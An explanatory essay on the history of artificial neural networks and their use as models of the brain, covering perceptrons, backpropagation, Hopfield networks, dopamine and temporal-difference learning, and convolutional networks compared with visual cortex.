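In 1958 the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published a network called the perceptron as a model of how the brain stores information. Kuzovkin (2020), in *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, calls it the first mechanism that could change its behaviour by learning from examples. Ashby's earlier homeostat also changed its own settings after failures, but it tried new ones at random, whereas in the perceptron each mistake determined the direction of the change.

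Rosenblatt's first purpose-built machine had 400 photocells, with largely random wiring to 512 intermediate units. Electric motors turned the dials that set the weights between those units and the outputs, and only these last weights could change. An output unit fires if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ≥ θ

where the x's are its inputs, the w's are their weights and θ is its threshold. Over the next few years Rosenblatt developed the learning rule that textbooks now give. If t is the correct output and y the actual one, each 1 or 0, then after every example

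- each weight wᵢ changes by (t − y)xᵢ
- the threshold θ changes by −(t − y).

If the unit responds correctly, its weights and threshold stay the same. If it fails to fire when it should, the weights on its active inputs increase and its threshold falls. If it fires when it shouldn't, those weights decrease and its threshold rises.

Suppose a unit with inputs A and B has to learn OR. Both weights and the threshold start at 0, and the examples repeat in the order 00, 01, 10, 11. The table lists each mistake and the weights and threshold after its correction.

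| Mistake | A, B | Correct output | Actual output | Weight of A | Weight of B | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After five corrections, the unit gives the correct output for all four examples. It is now the usual OR gate, with a weight of 1 on each of its two inputs and a threshold of 1.

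The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees this kind of success. If any weights and threshold classify all the examples correctly, the rule will find a correct setting after a finite number of mistakes. The proof treats the threshold as one more weight, on an input that is always −1. Suppose a solution of length 1, as a vector, gets every example right by a margin of at least γ, and no input vector is longer than R. Each correction increases the dot product of the current weights with this solution by at least γ, so after k corrections it is at least kγ. Each correction also adds at most R² to the squared length of the current weights, which is therefore at most kR². A dot product with a vector of length 1 cannot exceed the other vector's length, so kγ ≤ R√k, and

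k ≤ (R/γ)²

For the OR examples, R² is 3 and the largest possible γ is 1/3, so the unit could have made at most 27 mistakes starting from zero weights.

### Exclusive OR and the limits of perceptrons

The theorem applies only when a solution exists. Exclusive OR is the smallest case without one, because a threshold unit that computed it would have to satisfy four inequalities that cannot all hold.

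| A, B | Should the unit fire? | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | No | 0 < θ |
| 1, 0 | Yes | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0, 1 | Yes | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1, 1 | No | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth. So no weights, whether positive, negative or fractional, can satisfy all four inequalities.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed such limits in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They allowed a layer of fixed units between the image and the output, as in Rosenblatt's machine, and asked how much of the image those units must be connected to. A perceptron can decide whether the number of active points is odd only if at least one unit is connected to all the points. With two points, this task is exclusive OR. They also proved that if each unit can be connected to only a fixed number of points,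 no perceptron can determine whether a figure on a large enough image is in one piece.

*The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) repeats the common exaggeration that the critics concluded such networks would never solve any interesting problem. Minsky and Papert's theorems concern networks with one trainable layer. Two layers of McCulloch-Pitts neurons can compute exclusive OR, which had been clear since 1943. Minsky and Papert suspected that studying networks with more trainable layers would be "sterile", but they presented this as a judgement, not a theorem, and it turned out to be wrong.

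Papert later complained about the part he plays in the standard history. In *One AI or Many?*, on the website Daily Papert, he describes it as "a romantic story" in which cybernetics has two daughters. One builds models of intelligence from simplified neurons and the other from computer programs, and at first they are equally successful. The story leaves out a technical obstacle that existed regardless of what Minsky and Papert wrote. Rosenblatt's rule compares a unit's output with the correct one, but the examples do not specify a correct output for a hidden unit, which lies between the input and the output. The difficulty of deciding how much each connection contributed to an error is known as the credit assignment problem.

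### Backpropagation

The hard threshold makes credit assignment difficult because a slight change in a weight usually makes no difference to the output. Then, at one particular value, the output jumps. With a smooth function in its place, every small change in a weight produces a small change in the output, and calculus can determine its size and direction. A common choice was the sigmoid,

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

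which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and has a slope of σ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

Consider a chain of one input x, one hidden unit h and one output unit y:

h = σ(wx)

y = σ(vh)

The target is t, and the error to reduce is E = ½(t − y)². By the chain rule, the effect of the first weight w on the error is the product of the effects along the path from w to E:

dE/dw = −(t − y) × y(1 − y) × v × h(1 − h) × x

To reduce the error, w should move in the opposite direction, so

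Δw = η (t − y) y(1 − y) v h(1 − h) x

The weight v is nearer the output and has a shorter formula:

Δv = η (t − y) y(1 − y) h

Suppose that x = 1, w = 1, v = −1, t = 1 and η = 1.

1. The hidden unit's output is σ(1) = 0.731.
2. The final output is σ(−0.731) = 0.325, which is 0.675 too low.
3. Multiplying 0.675 by the output's slope, 0.219, gives an error signal of 0.148.
4. The output weight changes by 0.148 × 0.731 = 0.108, from −1 to −0.892.
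5. The error signal passes back through v, which was −1, and becomes −0.148. Multiplying by the hidden unit's slope, 0.197, and by x gives −0.029, so w falls from 1 to 0.971.

With the new weights the output is 0.344, slightly closer to the target. The weight w had to fall because the hidden unit inhibits the output, so the output rises when the hidden unit is less active. The calculation required knowing v, and this requirement later became the main biological objection to the method.

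In a larger network, a hidden unit adds up the error signals from all the units it feeds, each multiplied by the weight of the connection. The same calculation is then repeated one layer further back, which is why the method is called backpropagation. Paul Werbos described it for networks in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986, with exclusive OR among their examples. Unlike the perceptron rule, it is not generally guaranteed to find a solution, because a network can settle where every small change increases the error. But it works very well in practice, and *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, still calls it the state of the art for training artificial networks.

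### Hopfield's network

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network with loops (McCulloch and Pitts's "circles") that works as a memory. Each unit is either +1 or −1, and the weight between any two units is the same in both directions. To store a pattern, Hopfield used a version of Hebb's rule that adds 1 to the weight between two units if they agree in the pattern and subtracts 1 if they differ. To recall a pattern, the network updates one unit at a time, setting it to the sign of its total input.

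For example, four units can store the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1). If the network starts at (−1, +1, −1, −1), with the first unit wrong, that unit receives +1 from each of the other three. Its total input is +3, so it switches to +1, which completes the pattern.

Hopfield proved that the network must settle by defining an energy,

E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where sᵢ is the state of unit i and the sum covers every pair of units. An update can never raise this energy. In the example it falls from 0 to −6, and no further change can lower it. A network of N units could hold about 0.15N random patterns before recall became unreliable. Unlike McCulloch and Pitts's circulating impulse, a memory stored in the weights survives when the activity stops.

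Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that enabled machine learning with artificial neural networks. The committee highlighted Hinton's Boltzmann machine, which is related to Hopfield's network but has units that switch at random, with probabilities that depend on the network's energy. Training lowers the energy of states that resemble the data and raises the energy of others. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) presents this family of methods as an alternative to backpropagation, partly because each connection can change based only on the activity of the two units it joins.

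### What remains of the 1943 neuron

A present-day neural network multiplies lists of numbers by tables of weights and applies a threshold or something like it, as Olshausen and Hillar explain in *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI*. Its units have more general forms of the first three features in the table from 1943, but none of the last three.

| Feature | 1943 | Present-day networks |
|---|---|---|
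| Weighted inputs | A count of active excitatory synapses | A sum in which each weight can be any number |
| Nonlinearity | A hard threshold | Usually a continuous function, such as one that is zero for negative totals and rises steadily for positive ones |
| Composition | Outputs serve as inputs to other neurons | The same, often through many layers |
| Propositional meaning | Each firing stands for a statement that is true or false | A unit's activity is a number with no meaning assigned in advance |
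| Absolute inhibition | One inhibitory input always prevents firing | A negative weight subtracts from the total |
| Fixed wiring | The designer sets every connection | Training sets the weights |

The nonlinearity is essential. If units only added up their weighted inputs, a single layer could replace any number of layers, and the network could not compute exclusive OR.

Dropping absolute inhibition and fixed wiring made artificial units a little more like neurons, since real inhibition is often graded and real synapses change. But engineers made the threshold smooth so that they could use calculus, not because anyone had discovered smooth thresholds in neurons, whose impulses are all-or-none.

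### Crick's objections

Backpropagation soon attracted interest as a theory of learning in the brain. Francis Crick, who had discovered the structure of DNA with James Watson before turning to neuroscience, granted in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989) that the new algorithms had remarkable properties, but he thought most of the networks unrealistic. *Biased Random-Walk Learning* quotes him as calling backpropagation networks "unrealistic in almost every respect" and says he called for a brain-like algorithm that produces the same general kind of result.

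One of Crick's objections was that backpropagation, taken literally, needs information to travel rapidly back along the axon from each of its output synapses. In 1997 a team including the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo found an effect that looked similar. When they weakened a neuron's output synapse, the weakening spread back to the input synapses on its dendrites. Poo told Newswise (1997) that the team had "purposely called this phenomenon back propagation" because it might provide part of the mechanism for the algorithm. But the name came from the algorithm, and the experiment showed only that a change could spread backwards, not that it carried an error. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, add that signals travelling back inside axons are orders of magnitude too slow.

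Another objection is that the units in an ordinary artificial network only compute forwards, and a separate program works out the errors. The review *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* identifies this as a major historical criticism, because a real synapse seems to change only in response to nearby signals. Artificial networks also usually learn in two separate phases, one forward and one backward, whereas an animal has to keep acting while it learns.

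### Backward signals without copied weights

The most studied objection concerns v, the forward weight in the formula for Δw. A second set of neurons could carry error signals backwards, so they would not have to travel back along the same axons. But each backward synapse would still need the same strength as the matching forward synapse, and would have to change with it. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem. Neurons in the cortex are connected in both directions more often than chance would predict, but not always, and there is no evidence that the strengths of the two connections match exactly.

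Lillicrap and colleagues found that the backward weights do not have to match the forward weights. In their method, feedback alignment, the backward weights are random and never change. A tiny linear network shows how this can work. Let h = wx and y = vh, with x = 1, a target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5. The forward weight v starts at −0.5, so the backward weight of +1 has the wrong sign.

| Corrections | w | v | Output |
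|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1.13 | −0.19 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.49 | 0.85 |

The first correction makes the output worse, because the error signal pushes w the wrong way. But once w is positive, the ordinary rule for the output weight pushes v up until it is positive too. The forward weight then has the same sign as the backward weight, so the error signal pushes w the right way from then on.

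The same thing happened in larger simulations. Lillicrap and colleagues measured the angle between the random feedback signal and the one backpropagation would have sent. It started near 90 degrees, where the random signal is no help, and shrank as the network learned, though it never reached zero. On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, feedback alignment misclassified 2.1% of images and backpropagation 2.4%. When the researchers removed half of the forward and half of the backward connections at random, the error rate was still only 2.4%.

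These results show that this kind of learning does not require exact copies of the forward weights. They do not show whether brains use random feedback, because all the networks were simulated. The method may also be too weak for deep networks. Lillicrap and colleagues found that it could take advantage of a fourth layer, but *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* reports that its performance declines as networks get deeper.

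Forward and backward synapses might also develop matching weights without copying. If the two always change by the same amount, and their strengths slowly decay, any initial difference between them fades.

### Error signals as differences in activity

In 2020 Lillicrap, Hinton and others reviewed ways in which feedback in the cortex might teach without sending explicit errors. They argued that feedback could alter the activity of neurons in earlier layers, and that each synapse could learn from the difference this made. In one version, the network first responds freely and then responds again while something holds its output at the correct value. A connection between units i and j changes by

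Δwᵢⱼ = η (xᵢxⱼ with the correct output − xᵢxⱼ without it)

This applies Hebb's rule twice, once to strengthen connections and once to weaken them. When the output is already correct, the two terms cancel. Under some conditions, the resulting changes approximate those of backpropagation.

The brain would need a way to keep the two responses apart. One proposal separates them in space instead of time. The cortex's large pyramidal neurons receive most of their sensory input near the cell body, and much of their feedback from other areas on distant dendrites near the brain's surface. *Local processors*, a review of dendrites and artificial intelligence, describes how a mismatch between these inputs could serve as an error signal inside a single cell. Another design, in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, uses separate error neurons and lets the model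 learn continuously while it acts.

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, question whether the brain should approximate backpropagation at all. They propose a process called prospective configuration, in which neurons first settle into the activity that would produce the correct output, and synapses then change to make this activity permanent. In backpropagation, the weights change first, and the activity changes as a result.

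In one example, a bear expects to hear water and smell salmon whenever it sees a river. An ear injury then stops it from hearing the water, though it can still smell the salmon. Backpropagation weakens the connections from the sight of the river to the sound, including some that also lead to the smell, so the bear expects the smell less too. In prospective configuration, the shared hidden neurons become less active before the connections change. This would make the predicted smell too weak, so the network strengthens the connections to smell in the same step.

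In simulations, networks that learned this way forgot less when they switched between tasks, and learned faster from single examples. Song and colleagues also applied the idea to an experiment in which people moved a stick while a force disturbed it, in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. Later, a single trial paired the red background with the force previously used with blue. This changed how people moved when the background was next blue, although they had not seen blue on that trial.

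A small network with prospective configuration reproduced the effect because the force reactivated a hidden unit for the blue context, which allowed that unit's connections to change. With backpropagation, the unit stayed inactive, so h = 0 in the formula for Δv and its connections did not change.

This is evidence against one simple backpropagation model of the task, but only modest evidence for prospective configuration. Song and colleagues modelled an existing experiment, which other researchers had explained with a statistical model, and chose the learning rates that best fitted the data. Their main model also had a hidden unit for each background from the start, though they report that larger, more general networks gave the same result. The simulations used matching forward and backward weights.

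### Looking for teaching signals in mice

An experimenter looking for error signals in a brain needs to know whether each neuron should become more or less active, which is unknown in most tasks. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, designed a task in which they decided this themselves. They chose eight or ten neurons in a mouse's cortex and divided them at random into two equal groups. Activity in the first group turned a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the second turned it away. If the pattern reached the target angle within 28 seconds, the mouse received sugar water. Six mice learned to do this over two weeks, mainly by reducing the activity of the second group.

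The researchers used a microscope to record calcium signals, which reflect neural activity, near each cell body and further out along its main dendrite. They then calculated how much stronger or weaker each dendritic signal was than expected from the signal near the cell body. In simple theories of learning from reward, a single signal is broadcast to all the neurons, so it should affect both groups alike. Backpropagation instead requires opposite signals for the two groups, because they have opposite effects on the error.

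The dendritic signals in the two groups were opposite. When the pattern was moving towards the target, dendrites in the first group were relatively more active and those in the second relatively less, and when it moved away this reversed. The same relationship appeared in all six mice. When the researchers used light in other mice to activate inhibitory neurons that act on these dendrites, the opposing signals disappeared and learning was disrupted.

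*Nature* published the study in February 2026. In an MIT news article, the senior researcher, Mark Harnett, called it the first biological evidence that signals specific to individual neurons guide learning in the cortex. The researchers assigned the neurons to their groups at random, so the prediction could easily have failed, which makes the result much stronger evidence than a simulation.

These results are still not evidence of backpropagation in particular. The dendritic signals followed whether the error was rising or falling, whereas backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues think their results might fit a rival method, in which each neuron receives a target for its activity. They also acknowledge that the signals might be part of moment-to-moment control of the task rather than instructions to change synapses. Activating the inhibitory neurons does not settle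 this, because it also made the recorded cells less active overall. The researchers recalibrated the task to allow for this, but the light that activated the inhibitory neurons was on throughout and would have interfered with both control and learning.

In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) studied a more natural skill. They trained mice to lick one of two spouts in response to a sound, then moved both spouts to the right. The left spout was now in the way of licks aimed at the right one, and the typical rate of these misdirected licks rose from 6% to 42% of the trials that called for the right spout. The mice made a corrective movement after some mistakes but not others, so the researchers could separate a response to the error from a response to its correction.

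The outermost dendrites carried information that the cell bodies did not, as the dendritic theories require. But the distinctive activity after mistakes accompanied corrective movements rather than errors in general, and backpropagation would need an error signal whether or not the mouse corrected itself. The task and the brain area differed from those in Francioni and colleagues' experiment, so the two results do not contradict each other. Neither team followed an error signal from one layer of neurons back to an earlier one, or measured individual synapses changing in response to it.

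## Trained networks and learning algorithms used to explain brains

Neuroscientists have yet to show that brains use backpropagation, but another algorithm from computer science, temporal-difference learning, has done much better as a theory of the brain. Psychologists studied how animals learn to expect food, computer scientists turned the findings into an algorithm, and neuroscientists used the algorithm to explain the activity of dopamine neurons. Researchers have since tried to explain the brain with artificial vision and language networks. They usually judge these networks by how well they predict recordings of brain activity, a weaker test than it seems.

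### From conditioning to an algorithm

Ivan Pavlov showed that an animal learns to respond to a neutral signal, such as a sound, if food regularly follows it. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin found that presenting the signal and the food close together is not enough for the animal to learn. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) describe a typical case in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*. A rat learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then presents the light together with a sound, again followed by food. The rat still expects food after the light but learns nothing about the sound. Psychologists call this blocking, and the usual explanation is that the rat learns nothing new because the food no longer surprises it.

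In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed this idea in a formula. In a simplified form it is

ΔV = α(λ − ΣV)

Here V is the strength of the association between one cue and the reward, ΣV is the total strength for all the cues present, λ is the maximum the reward can support, and α sets the speed of learning. If λ is 1 and the light's strength has already reached 1, the difference in brackets is 0 when the sound is added to the light, so the sound's strength stays at 0. If the light and sound had both been new and equally noticeable, each would have ended up at 0.5.

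Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) point out in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that the formula works trial by trial and leaves out time within a trial. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the formula to make predictions from moment to moment. In their method, temporal-difference (TD) learning, the value V of a moment is the total reward expected from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

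A learner could wait until all the rewards had arrived before correcting its predictions, but it would have to remember every earlier prediction. TD learning avoids this by comparing neighbouring moments. If the predictions are right, the value now should on average equal the reward r received on the way to the next moment, plus the discounted value of that next moment. Any difference is an error:

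δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The algorithm then adds a fraction of δ to V(now).

Suppose a light comes on, a moment passes, and a monkey gets a drop of juice worth 1. Let γ be 0.9 and the learning rate 0.5, with all values starting at 0. On the first trial, the juice produces an error of 1, which raises the value of the waiting moment to 0.5. On the second trial, passing from the light to the waiting moment produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the light gains a value of 0.225 before the juice arrives. Over many trials, the waiting moment's value approaches 1 and the light's approaches 0.9.

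### Dopamine and reward prediction errors

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send their axons to regions involved in motivation and goal-directed behaviour. Wolfram Schultz's group recorded from single dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning to touch a lever when a small light came on. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the monkey received its reward. After several days of training, they fired after the light instead and no longer responded to the reward. If the monkey made a mistake and got no reward, the neurons fired below their usual rate at the time the reward should have come.

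According to the British Neuroscience Association, Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist then working in California, realised that this pattern corresponded to the TD error, a signal already known in artificial intelligence and also called a reward prediction error. The table applies the formula to the juice example. The monkey cannot tell when the light will come on, so the value just before the light comes on is about 0.

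| Event | r | γV(next) | V(now) | Error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising juice, before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Light, after training | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | +0.81 | Burst |
| Predicted juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| Predicted juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Pause |

The pause is the most impressive part of the match. It came more than a second after the light, with nothing happening in between, so the neurons' activity must have depended on when the monkey expected the juice.

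Sutton and Barto based their algorithm partly on the behaviour of animals, so it is not surprising that it reproduces blocking. But they had not used recordings of dopamine neurons, which could have behaved quite differently, so the match was new evidence about the brain, although the main recordings already existed when Schultz and colleagues compared them with the algorithm. The group also predicted that if several cues came in a row, the burst would move to the earliest reliable one, and that leaving out a cue in the middle would cause a pause. *Updating dopamine reward signals*, a 2013 review, describes a later multi-step task in which monkeys' dopamine responses closely followed the size of the TD error.

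The match was incomplete, as only 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons showed these responses. In *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) pointed out that the neurons fire very slowly at rest, which leaves them little room to signal a negative error by slowing down. Schultz and colleagues also had to assume that the brain has a separate signal for each interval after the light, and admitted that virtually nothing was known about how it could track time this way.

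Stimulating dopamine neurons is a stronger test than recording from them. In a blocking experiment, a rat already expects the food when a new cue is added, so the food should produce no prediction error and the rat should learn little about the cue. If dopamine acts as the error signal, an artificial burst when the food arrives should make the rat learn about the new cue. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues activated rats' dopamine neurons with light at that moment and found that the rats did learn about it.

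This shows that dopamine can drive learning, but not that it signals an error about value. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, object that stimulation studies do not generally test learning where a prediction error would naturally occur. In their experiments, bursts of dopamine helped rats learn which event followed a cue, whether or not that event was rewarding, but did not make the cue valuable in itself. Other experiments found that rats need dopamine even to learn that one neutral stimulus follows another. Errors about value alone cannot explain this, but errors in predicting what happens next, whether or not it is rewarding, might.

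### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

The standard TD algorithm learns a single prediction, the average reward. AI researchers found that programs learned much better when they made many predictions at once, ranging from optimistic to pessimistic. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, asked whether dopamine neurons also make a range of predictions.

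The range of predictions arises from a small change to the algorithm. Each unit multiplies positive errors by one learning rate and negative errors by another. Suppose that rewards of 2, 6 and 10 are equally likely. A unit that gives both kinds of error equal weight settles at the average, 6. If positive errors count three times as much, the unit settles at 7.6, where they balance the negative ones:

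3 × (10 − 7.6) = (7.6 − 2) + (7.6 − 6)

If negative errors count three times as much as positive ones, the prediction settles at 4.4. A reward of 6 is then below the optimistic unit's prediction and above the pessimistic unit's, so the same reward should make some dopamine neurons fire faster and others slow down. Under the standard theory, all of them should respond in the same direction.

The researchers examined recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid, chosen at random. When the amount was 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their resting rate and 10 fired significantly below it. Random noise could not account for the difference. They used half of each neuron's data to estimate the reward size at which it switched from slowing down to speeding up, and this estimate predicted its switching point in the other half. Neurons that responded more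 steeply to positive errors also switched at larger rewards, as the algorithm requires.

In a second task, different odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. Of 31 neurons, 10 had significantly optimistic responses to the 50% odour and 9 had significantly pessimistic ones, compared with about 3 expected by chance. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports a similar range of predictions in single neurons of the primate frontal cortex.

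This is one of the best examples of people learning something about brains from a machine. Programmers adopted the range of predictions because it improved their programs, and the original dopamine theory gave no reason to expect it in neurons.

### A rival account of dopamine

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) argued in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that earlier experiments could not distinguish TD learning from a rival theory. In that theory, when a reward arrives, an animal learns by searching its memory for cues that came before rewards more often than chance would predict.

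Suppose that a tone sounds 10 times and a drop of sugar water always follows, but the animal also gets 30 drops without a tone. Looking forwards, the tone predicts sugar perfectly. Looking backwards, only 10 of the 40 drops had a tone before them. In Jeong and colleagues' theory, dopamine signals whether an event is one whose cause is worth learning, and this signal often resembles a reward prediction error. They devised eleven experiments on mice in which the two theories should differ, including these five:

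| Situation | Prediction-error theory | Causal theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced mice get sugar at random times | Dopamine response to sugar shrinks with experience | It grows | It grew |
| Sugar arrives after a longer gap than usual | Smaller response | Larger response | Larger |
| The wait between cue and sugar increases permanently from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the cue falls | Little or no change | No significant change |
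| Sugar stops following the cue | Response to the cue disappears as the mice stop licking | It continues | It continued |
| A second cue comes during the wait for sugar | Dopamine drops | A weaker positive response | A weaker positive response |

These tests are well designed because the theories predict different outcomes. But the predictions of TD learning also depend on how the modeller represents the time between rewards, and nobody has measured how the brain represents it. Changing the representation can sometimes make the theory fit results that seemed to contradict it.

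In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion. Their mice learned that an odour predicted water. One group then received extra water without warning, and another received it after a different odour. The first odour now preceded a smaller share of the rewards in both groups, so the causal theory predicted a weaker dopamine response in both. The dopamine response and the mice's licking weakened only in the group whose extra water came without warning.

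TD learning can explain why the response weakened. Unexpected water makes the time between trials more valuable, so V(now) is higher just before the odour arrives, and the error when it arrives is smaller. In the earlier example, if the moment before the light had a value of 0.3 instead of 0, the error at the light would fall from 0.81 to 0.51. But to account for both groups, the model needs a suitable representation of the time between trials.

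*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends the causal theory. If the mice treated the two odours as similar, a familiar kind of cue still preceded every reward in the second group, which could have protected the original association. Confirming this would require measuring how far the mice generalised from one odour to the other.

A simpler experiment by the same laboratory supports the causal theory. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained mice to expect sugar water after a tone. The mice needed an average of 94 trials to learn when trials were about a minute apart, but only 8.8 when they were ten minutes apart. Both groups therefore took about an hour and a half, and nine out of ten trials in the first group apparently made no difference. With the longer gap, the dopamine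 response to the tone also appeared after 3.6 trials instead of 36.

A TD model can reproduce these numbers with a learning rate ten times higher for the second group. But the usual versions treat the learning rate as a free parameter, so they do not explain why it should rise in proportion to the time between rewards. The causal theory does explain this, because it holds that learning happens when a reward arrives and that the amount learned depends on how rare rewards are.

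Many of these experiments measure learning by how much a mouse licks before the reward comes. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) question this measure in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*. Mice that had fully learned a task still licked more on trials where the odour produced more dopamine. In most conditions, licking also increased just after spontaneous peaks of dopamine between trials. Hennig and colleagues conclude, within a TD model, that dopamine affects licking directly as well as through learning. So a change in licking may not mean the mouse has learned anything new.

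Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers to improve the TD theory significantly or abandon it. Either outcome would count in the theory's favour under the test for circular reasoning, because the theory was precise enough for researchers to find, by experiment, where it fails.

### From cat neurons to convolutional networks

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some, which they called simple cells, responded to a bar or edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Complex cells also responded best to one angle, but anywhere within a small area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell collects signals from several simple cells that respond best to the same angle in neighbouring places.

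The Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima used this arrangement in his Neocognitron (1980), a network in which layers of S-cells alternated with layers of C-cells. Each S-cell detected a feature in one small patch of the image, and each C-cell responded if any of several neighbouring S-cells did. Later layers combined simple features into more complicated ones, and the network could recognise a written character even if it was slightly shifted or distorted.

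Modern convolutional networks have a similar structure, but programmers usually train them by backpropagation. Each feature detector, or filter, applies the same weights at every position. For example, the filter (−1, +1) subtracts the brightness of each point from that of the point to its right. It turns the row 0 0 0 1 1 1 into 0 0 1 0 0, with a 1 at the edge between dark and light. If the edge moves one place to the left, so does the 1. A pooling unit that takes the largest of these outputs produces 1 in both cases, much as a complex cell responds to an edge in several places. In 2012 a large convolutional network won a major photograph-classification competition by a wide margin, and neuroscientists began to compare such networks with the visual cortex.

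### Predicting a monkey's visual cortex

In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues published an influential comparison with the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, a late stage of visual processing that helps monkeys to recognise objects. Their method, which is now common, works as follows:

1. Show thousands of images to both a monkey and a network.
2. Record the response y at one site in the monkey's brain, and the activities x₁, x₂ and so on of the network's units.
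3. Using some of the images, find the weights that make b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … as close as possible to y.
4. Use the same weights to predict the site's response to the remaining images.
5. Divide the proportion of variance explained by the most that any model could explain, since neurons respond slightly differently each time they see the same image.

If this variability limits even a perfect model to explaining 60% of the variance, a network that explains 30% scores 50%.

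The top layer of Yamins and colleagues' best network explained about 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, roughly twice as much as earlier models. The layer below predicted V4, an earlier visual area, better than the top layer did. The researchers had optimised the network only to recognise objects, without fitting its filters to neural recordings. Among the many networks they tried, those that recognised objects better also tended to predict IT better.

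Kuzovkin made a similar comparison using electrodes inside the brains of human patients. Fast electrical rhythms in the visual cortex matched the network's layers in order, from the earliest visual areas to the latest.

This ordering is rather weak evidence about the brain, because engineers had taken the idea of successive layers from research on the visual cortex. The success in IT is better evidence, because nobody had built the responses of IT neurons into the network, and it might have recognized objects using features that didn't help predict those responses.

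Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues disputed how much these scores prove in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023). Most of the scores come from large collections of images in which many properties vary together. An elephant has both a distinctive shape and a distinctive skin texture, so a network that recognises it by texture may predict the activity of a brain that recognises it by shape. Separating the two requires varying one without the other, as Robert Geirhos and colleagues had done with images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People usually saw a cat, but standard networks usually classified the image as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues argued that networks with high scores fail to account for most findings from controlled experiments of this kind.

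Several groups published replies alongside the paper. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues proposed adding the psychological experiments to the tests that every model must take. They also argued that a rival theory must be able to process actual images before anyone can compare it fairly with a network. Tal Golan, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues replied that deep networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses, so the failure of some networks does not refute the approach. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that one network's success does little to support networks in general. In their response, Bowers and colleagues agreed that deep networks will be important for modelling vision, but maintained that many claims about the networks' similarity to people were unjustified.

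### Inferring a mechanism from a good fit

Guest and Martin (2023) identify a logical mistake behind some of these claims in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*. Researchers often seem to reason like this:

- If a model's activity correlates with brain data, the model does what people do.
- This model's activity correlates with brain data.
- Therefore this model does what people do.

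The conclusion follows from the premises, but Guest and Martin think hardly anyone would defend the first premise if they saw it written down. Researchers can reasonably believe the reverse, that if a model does what people do, its activity will correlate with brain data. But the conclusion does not follow from this and the observed correlation. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. An example is arguing that it must have rained because rain wets the street and the street is wet, when someone may have washed the street.

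Guest and Martin illustrate the problem with two clocks that look identical and show the same time, although one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Studying the microchip does not explain how the clockwork works.

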